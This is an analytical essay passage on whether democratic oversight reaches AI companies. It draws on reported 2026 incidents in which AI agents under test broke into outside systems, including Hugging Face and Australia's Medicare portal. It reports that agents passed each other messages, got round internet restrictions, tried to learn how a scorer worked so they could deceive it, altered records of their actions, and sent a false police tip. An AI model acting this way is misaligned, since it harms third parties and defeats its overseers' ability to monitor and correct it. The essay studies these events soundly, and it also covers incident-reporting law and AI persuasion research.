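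Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann placed his hopes in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Popper's piecemeal engineering also relies on small decisions, but it requires only that people can reverse them, not that they be correct. When people cannot reverse a decision, the burden of proof has to fall on those who want to make it. Robert Kehoe offered to withdraw leaded petrol if it proved dangerous, but a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. It should therefore have to convince an independent body beforehand that they are safe, as American drug companies have had to do with new drugs since 1938. This requirement would sometimes do harm, since regulators who hold back a dangerous drug can also hold back a useful one, and patients may die waiting for it.

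Precaution can also be dangerous. In a later paper, Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. If each draw independently has a 1% chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in 100 draws is 63%. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that independent draws are an unrealistic model of technology, because earlier inventions can make later ones less dangerous. Constant surveillance of everybody, which the urn model might seem to justify, would also help a ruler entrench himself. MacAskill expects governments to have strong reasons to introduce such surveillance during a period of rapid AI progress.

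The most useful advantage of democracies here may be that they can take back powers they granted out of fear. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013, and Congress voted to end it two years later. The correction took almost fourteen years and depended on a man willing to break the law and leave the country. If AI systems had done his job, there might have been nobody to expose the programme.

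## Whether democratic scrutiny reaches private AI companies

Congress could end the secret collection of phone records because the government ran the programme. Private companies run the most capable AI systems, and voters cannot remove those companies' leaders. Even a company's directors may find it hard to remove them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who dismissed him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholders' votes, so the other shareholders could not dismiss him even if they all agreed.

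The sixth premise of the error-correction argument, that democratic institutions reach the people and companies that build AI, could still be true. It holds only if outsiders can find out about a company's mistakes and make the company act on them. A series of incidents in 2026 provides the best evidence so far.

### Nine incidents

During the year, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) interfered with outside computer systems, or tried to, in ways their developers say were unintended. Most were being trained or tested at the time. The table relies mainly on Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and for Australia on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. A dash marks a date missing from the timeline. Transluce is a research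 lab that evaluates AI systems.

| Target, and the agent's developer | Incident | Company knew | Public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, an AI company (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | The prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
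| One company (Meta) | – | – | 5 August | Meta |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| US Education Department website, failed attempt (apparently OpenAI) | – | – | 25 September | Transluce |
| Library and Archives Canada, failed attempts (developer unconfirmed) | 28 May and 9 June | – | 28 September | Transluce |
| Philadelphia police website, false tip about a murder (Anthropic) | 18 July | – | 9 October | Anthropic |
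| A developer on GitHub, attempted deception (Anthropic) | Summer | – | 23 October | Anthropic |

By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face within days because the victim noticed it and had no reason to keep quiet. OpenAI took longer to learn that it was responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

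One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same message board, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI discovered the attack about eight weeks after the team's first observation. The engineers' warnings after Davis-Besse were handled in much the same way.

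OpenAI disclosed these missed warnings only on 26 August, five weeks after it admitted responsibility. The British government likewise disclosed the Windscale fire much sooner than it disclosed the causes.

On the same day, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, based on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. It corrected OpenAI's (2026) first explanation, given on 21 July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their motive. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their inquiry did not cover the warnings of May and June.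 OpenAI also omitted from its own report the exact instructions it had given the agents.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

Disclosure took much longer in the Medicare case, and the government caused part of the delay. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into the statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It retrieved some non-public data but, according to the government, no personal information. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI notified the agency that runs Medicare, using an email address meant for security tips from the public.

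Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after a telephone call with Altman. His announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell anyone outside the company, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. The emails also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

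The deputy prime minister had met Altman in early September. Other people at OpenAI already knew by then, but Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said that Altman did not know.

### Who was able to notice

Outsiders noticed a few of these incidents themselves. Hugging Face saw an intruder on its servers, and Transluce found the attempts on the American and Canadian websites. In the Australian case, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent its email.

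Most of the evidence is in the companies' own records, which are enormous. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 specialised processors. No newspaper or parliamentary committee could search on that scale, even if the company handed over all of its records.

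The press was more effective once it knew what to ask. The same testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations. Anthropic reported its cases on 30 July, and Meta disclosed one six days later. Google disclosed one only after another six weeks, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Competition probably helped at first, because one company's admission made its rivals' silence look worse, but it evidently did not put enough pressure on Google.

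### What the companies changed

The companies acted faster than any government could have. OpenAI disabled the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also changed its emergency rules after the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

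Despite these measures, another agent in training got round OpenAI's restrictions on internet access on 20 September. The company responded much faster than it had the first time, saying within days that it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where this involved software tools. It then shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become much better at completing tasks but sometimes took unauthorised actions.

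Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. It also changed its training after the false police tip.

These pauses were real and expensive, but each company chose its own conditions for ending them. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after publishing its report on Hugging Face, and a week later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its engineers may have had good reasons, but outsiders had to take those reasons on trust, much as the IAEA's advisers had to take many of the Soviet reactor repairs on trust.

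OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Employees know more than outsiders, and a company that depends on a few hundred scarce specialists cannot easily ignore them. But they are an unreliable substitute for public accountability. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same power to bring back Altman, and many of them stood to make a lot of money from a share sale planned under his leadership.

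### What public bodies changed

Australia's parliament got the clearest results. On 6 October its committee on AI questioned Kwon in Sydney. He said OpenAI had kept quiet because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to tell people even with partial information. He and Anthropic's representative both said their companies would welcome a legal duty to report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes Kwon as saying that "the representatives of society need to make more decisions".

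On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* describes plans for a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. On reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has since committed itself to the principle and intends to make frontier AI companies report incidents promptly and admit independent evaluators.

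The parliamentary committee's final report made 46 further recommendations, including that evaluators be given access similar to that of employees. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that none of them changes the law by itself. The government expects to legislate in 2027.

OpenAI will probably not be punished for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no existing law, and that federal police told the committee they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Criminal liability usually depends on intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the breach. One proposed solution is an offence of failing to prevent such harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is guilty if someone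 working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

American inquiries had changed less. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and several other states asked it to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the main AI companies. Investigators can force companies to hand over evidence that a reporter could not obtain. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

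The new Congress may do more. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' plans include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members also intends to investigate the causes of AI incidents as they happen and tell the rest of Congress what it finds.

### What companies must report by law

US federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI systems. The main disclosure rules come from two US states and the European Union.

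| Rule | Who must report | What | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
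| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies that signed | No duty enforceable in law | No legal deadline | None |

Illinois has taken up the same subject in a measure known as SB 315.

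California's definition is narrow. It covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. (The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.)
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
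- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it in California. The Hugging Face attack is more debatable. Some of the agents altered records of their actions, which might count as deceiving their developer, but OpenAI could dispute that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

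When a company must report an incident, it tells California's Office of Emergency Services, not the victim or the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Companies must also publish their safety plans, but they may redact trade secrets. China's incident-reporting rules don't include reporting to the public either. Unlike their Chinese counterparts, however, American legislators can demand more disclosure and American reporters can publish leaked information.

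The EU has much stronger powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also accept deadlines for a first report on an incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harms such as serious injuries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. It is doubtful whether it covers models a company never meant to release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

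Deadlines also don't shorten the time before a company notices a problem. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have cut the 97-day delay by 26 days. More than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, and shortening that part would require a duty to monitor agents while they work.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding. An auditor could reveal a great deal, but a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, and voters might not find out.

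### Whistleblowers

Employees of AI companies have limited legal protection if they warn the public. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not apply if they go to a newspaper. The Act also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously within the company.

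New York's RAISE Act has no similar section, although the state's general labour law protects people who report serious public dangers to the authorities. The EU protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, but this is unlikely to help an engineer in San Francisco. Workers protected by the EU rules may also go to the press if the authorities fail to respond in time or the danger is imminent.

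American trade secrets law makes an exception for people who give secret information to the government in confidence, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of the law. If no law forbids what the company did, the exception may not apply. An engineer who had discovered the Medicare breach in August might have struggled to find anyone outside OpenAI she could safely tell.

Companies have also used contracts to keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice within days after the news site Vox reported it. The reporting corrected a mistake without any new rule, because a source was willing to talk and the company was embarrassed.

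### Lobbying and federal pre-emption

Industry lobbying has weakened several of these laws before they took effect. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours. The governor vetoed it after much of the industry objected, and the law he signed a year later allows 15 days. New York's legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated them down to a tenth of those amounts. Some of the objections were reasonable, since a company may have little to report after three days. The public interest in smaller fines is harder to see. California's maximum fine for one violation equals the amount OpenAI says it spends in two days on searching its records. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion of revenue would be $600 million.

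The industry has had less success with pre-emption, which means getting the federal government to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it.

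President Trump tried to achieve the same thing by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Neither an order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law, but a lawsuit may have an effect even without a judgment. Broadband Breakfast reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled.

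Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her version would also make companies report more incidents and disclose how they use AI to build more capable AI. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to preserve states' authority over how people use AI and leave national and international risks to the federal government. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes this position as bipartisan.

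Matt Schruers, head of CCIA, argued at a debate reported by Keith that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. That is a fair complaint about some laws, such as those that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the data they may keep to do it. But it is a weak objection to California's and New York's incident-reporting laws, because they apply only to companies that can afford some of the largest training runs in the world.

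### Whether hearings can replace rules

The events of 2026 partly support Condoleezza Rice's confidence in reporters and hearings. A reporter's question made Google admit to three break-ins. The Australian hearing made OpenAI explain itself in public, and a senator's request produced the emails that revealed the government's own delays. If OpenAI had breached a government website in China, the breach might have remained secret for years.

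But in the Australian case each of these steps depended on an email that OpenAI did not have to send. A committee can subpoena a company's records only if it suspects that something has happened, and a reporter needs a source. Victims who do not know that an agent entered their systems cannot sue, and some who do know may prefer to cooperate with the company. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI worked closely with the company and gave it special access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models.

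Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $5 million in lost contracts and legal fees. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out, in which case it will lose the same $5 million and pay a $1 million fine. Silence will cost an average of $600,000, far less than disclosure. The fine would have to exceed $45 million to make disclosure cheaper. If outsiders had a 90% chance of finding out, the $1 million fine would be enough.

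Rules and scrutiny therefore work best together. A small fine can be effective if whistleblowers, auditors and researchers are likely to expose a company that hides something. A hearing can achieve far more if the law already requires the company to keep records and report what it finds. Rice's mechanism supports protecting the press and congressional oversight, but it is a weak argument against a duty to report.

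Australia's proposals would also make it less risky for companies to report incidents honestly. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The parliamentary committee also wants to stop regulators from punishing companies based on information they were compelled to give certain authorities, though regulators could still investigate independently. This is a sensible trade-off if it gets more incidents reported, although a company might escape punishment for real negligence by confessing early.

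A duty to report incidents to officials would still not guarantee that voters learn about them. When the Australian government accepted its review's recommendations about reporting incidents, it did not publish the review's findings about the government's own incidents.

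## Whether AI weakens the press and public debate

The seventh premise of the error-correction argument is that democratic institutions keep working as AI spreads. A duty to report AI incidents, for example, will achieve little if newspapers cannot pay reporters to follow them up, or if officials who consult the public cannot tell which replies came from people. AI could damage these institutions by out-arguing critics, taking income from the press, flooding consultations with fake opinions, or making everyone depend on a few companies for information. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

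### Persuasion

AI can already persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

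| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Their coaching also let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. They still lost, mainly because the AI could say more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

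In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

Participants could not tell when they were being misled, which is the most worrying result for error correction. They were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up whether few or many of its claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Public debate helps correct mistakes only if true criticism tends to do better than false denials. A company that wanted to discredit a whistleblower could have a chatbot answer her with thirty plausible claims, and few listeners would check them.

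Some of the same researchers had already found that making a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But under this instruction, only 62% of the claims from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

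These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people have these conversations, and few people outside a paid survey will argue about politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes. If a campaign persuaded 2% of voters to do so, average opinion would shift by about a quarter of a point that day, and 0.04 of a point would remain months later. Nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up in people who talk to a chatbot every day.

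AI can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Costello and others have since shown that AI can persuade people to adopt such theories too.

### News traffic and revenue

A reader who finds the answer in an AI summary has less reason to visit the newspaper that supplied it. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured this with a browser extension that hid Google's summaries from a randomly chosen group of American users for two weeks. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, users who saw the summary clicked on an ordinary result 0.38 times on average, compared with 0.61 times for users whose summaries were hidden. The summaries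 cut clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in a revision reported by PPC Land. They did not make users more satisfied or make them search more often.

The experiment covered all websites, so the effect on news sites may be larger or smaller. Suppose a newspaper gets 40% of its visits from search, and summaries appear on half of the searches that would have led to it. If summaries cut clicks from those searches by 38%, the newspaper would lose about 8% of its visits. Many newspapers could survive that, but American newspapers were already in trouble, and more than a third have closed since 2005.

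The evidence on revenue is thinner, and some of it comes from companies trying to win lawsuits. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025, claiming that its income from links to online shops had fallen by more than a third from its peak. It blamed a loss of search traffic. Google replied that its summaries send readers to a wider range of websites.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that visits to American newspaper sites fell after Google introduced AI summaries in May 2024. But Google also changed how it ranked results that August, so they could not say how much of the fall was due to AI. About three quarters of the leading publishers had asked AI companies not to crawl their sites. This seems to have backfired, since large publishers that did so lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks, perhaps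 because chatbots stopped mentioning them.

Newspapers had not responded by hiring fewer journalists. The share of their job advertisements for editorial work rose. Job advertisements do not show how many journalists lost their jobs, but they do not support the claim that AI has already eliminated most newsroom jobs.

Investigative reporting is probably the kind of journalism most vulnerable to AI summaries. A newspaper might spend $200,000 finding out what an AI company has concealed, and an AI summary could then repeat the main findings within minutes. Rival newspapers have always copied scoops, but they rarely answered a reader's question before she reached the original.

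### Machine-written comments and fake accounts

Officials are supposed to learn from public consultations about harms they have overlooked. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments on the federal website, and people he tested could not tell them from genuine comments. He then told the agency what he had done. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by a language model. Legislators answered the model's emails almost as often as the students' emails.

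People can commit this kind of fraud without AI. The US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them under invented names. But AI could make such fraud harder to detect, because investigators often spot fake comments by their repeated wording, and a language model can word each one differently.

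Such campaigns may already have influenced decisions. The air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas heaters, and narrowly voted the plan down in June 2025. A consultant had gathered comments through a service that advertises its use of AI, and some of the supposed writers told officials they had not written the comments sent in their names. The plan also had many genuine opponents, so it might have failed anyway.

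Even obviously fake comments can do harm by burying the genuine ones. Suppose 200 patients write to a health regulator about an AI system, and ten of them describe the same dangerous fault. An official who reads 100 comments a day will find all ten within two days. If somebody adds 20,000 generated comments, she will need 202 days to read them all. Checking identities would help, but it would also discourage employees who want to report a fault anonymously.

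AI can also run fake social media accounts. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its Claude model to manage more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when each should comment on or share other people's posts. None of their posts went viral. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign involving about 25,000 TikTok accounts. It is unclear how much AI contributed. The court's decision cancelled millions of valid votes on disputed evidence, though Romanians voted again the following May.

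### What happened in elections

Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or fakery in the 2024 British general election and 11 in that year's European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that these cases had measurably changed the results, though many people had predicted that fake videos would disrupt the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world that year and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

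These findings are more reassuring about fake videos, which reporters and rival campaigns can see and expose, than about private conversations. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025 found effects of around 10 points. The participants were volunteers, and nobody has shown that chatbots decided an election. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A misleading private message is much harder for reporters to find than a fake video.

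Politicians can also exploit people's doubts about what is real. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain support by falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. This worked when people had read about the scandal but not when they had seen it on video. If people stop trusting video, politicians may be able to dismiss scandals caught on video too.

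### Depending on the companies under scrutiny

News organisations increasingly take money from the AI companies they report on. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI use its articles in a deal reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Vox's parent company signed a deal with OpenAI in the same month that Vox exposed OpenAI's treatment of departing staff. Vox kept publishing critical articles about OpenAI, so such deals do not automatically prevent criticism. A smaller publisher that relied on one AI company for a fifth of its income might be more cautious about criticising that company.

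AI companies could also influence what people read about them more directly. Someone who asks a chatbot whether its developer has a good safety record relies on the developer's own product to select the criticism. The chatbot could be biased without anyone ordering it to be. For example, training it to avoid unproven accusations against anyone might also make it evasive about accurate ones. Officials face the same problem. If a senator's staff ask ChatGPT to summarise a 91-page report about OpenAI's agents, they may never read what the summary leaves out.

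There has been at least one clear case of such filtering. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns the company, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. The correction was quick, but it was possible only because Grok displayed its instructions to users, who could not have read a preference trained into its weights.

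A slight bias would be easier to hide. Suppose an unbiased chatbot would mention a serious incident in half of its answers about a company, and the company's own chatbot mentions it in 40%. Nobody would notice from a few conversations. Researchers who asked each chatbot about the company 1,000 times would easily detect the difference, though they would need a reliable standard for an unbiased answer. People could also ask a rival company's chatbot, which should work well for a scandal at one company but less well for a regulation that all the companies oppose.

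Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to their systems, because suppliers can decide which positions a model will generate arguments for. This is still mostly a forecast, but companies that control access to information have favoured themselves before. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, after an investigation that began in 2010. Google lost its final appeal in 2024.

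### AI as a help to scrutiny

AI also makes mistakes easier to find. The Invisible Institute, a non-profit newsroom in Chicago, used machine learning to search thousands of police misconduct files and found 54 allegations that officers had mishandled missing-person cases. Reading the files by hand would have taken reporters away from other work for months. Searching AI companies' records may require AI, since even OpenAI needed AI models to search its own.

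Chatbots can inform voters too. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used one to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. In their experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. These chatbots were not told to persuade anyone, which may explain why the results look so different from those of the persuasion experiments.

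AI has also helped people who disagree to find common ground. In a Google DeepMind experiment with more than 5,000 people in Britain, an AI system read the opinions of a small group's members and drafted a statement for all of them to endorse. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. In 2024 Taiwan's government brought together 447 citizens online to discuss fraudulent advertisements that use fake images of celebrities. They met in small groups with an automated moderator. That summer parliament passed a law requiring platforms to check who their advertisers are.

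These tools help with different steps of error correction. The Chicago reporters noticed a problem, while the Taiwanese citizens helped their government decide what to do about one. Neither tool replaces a newspaper that can publicise a fault against the wishes of those responsible, and a mediator built by Google would be a poor choice for a debate about regulating Google.

### Bremmer's challenge

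In an August essay in The Jakarta Post (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that AI could reverse the usual advantage of open societies and "render closed political systems more stable than open ones". His earlier theory, the J-curve, held that mature democracies are stable because they are open and established autocracies because they are closed, while countries in between are the least stable. He now fears that AI will give autocrats far better surveillance, and that transparency and checks and balances will become liabilities in a period of rapid change.

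Part of this is plausible, since facial recognition has already helped Chinese local governments reduce unrest. Persuasive AI may also help autocrats more than it harms democracies. Rival parties in a democracy can use it against each other, so some of their efforts will cancel out, but a government that controls every legal chatbot has no such rival.

But a stable government can still fail to correct its errors. Mao's government was stable enough to survive the Great Leap Forward, and that stability let him persist with the policy. If AI makes autocrats harder to overthrow, they will have less reason to admit mistakes. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI may also repeat autocrats' errors back to them. Bremmer's argument therefore challenges the comparison only if AI slows error correction more in democracies than in autocracies.

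The evidence so far does not show that AI has weakened the press or public debate. AI has reduced visits to websites and can change people's minds in experiments, but researchers have not found that it has stopped newspapers from exposing mistakes or decided an election. Still, democracies could become less safe even if they remain better than autocracies at correcting mistakes. Suppose AI lengthens the time a democracy takes to correct a mistake from one year to eighteen months, and the time an autocracy takes from three years to four. In the earlier model, if a mistake takes 1.7 years on average to become irreversible, the democracy's chance of correcting it in time falls from 63% to about 53%, and the autocracy's falls from 37% to about 30%.

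### Democratic decline from other causes

Politicians have recently done more measurable damage to American democracy than AI has. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, combines experts' ratings of countries' institutions into a liberal democracy score from 0 to 1. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States' score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The report blames the Trump administration's concentration of power in the presidency and its attacks on the press and other critics.

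Congressional oversight declined especially sharply. The experts' rating of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3 in two years, on a scale from 0 to 4. This decline gives reason to doubt Condoleezza Rice's confidence in congressional hearings. A Congress that will not question the president is unlikely to scrutinise a national AI programme that he supports, although it might still investigate private companies.

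Other organisations have recorded a much smaller decline than V-Dem. Figures collected by Pew Research Center show that between 2024 and 2025 the American score fell from 84 to 81 out of 100 at Freedom House, and from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10 at the Economist Intelligence Unit. All three measures depend on judgement, and V-Dem's experts may have overreacted to recent events, but all three show a decline.

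V-Dem had also not yet reassessed American elections, which it does only in election years. Its founding director, Staffan Lindberg, called the 2026 midterms "a critical test", according to the V-Dem Institute. The Democrats' victory that November suggests that voters could still punish a government, and the new Congress may revive oversight.

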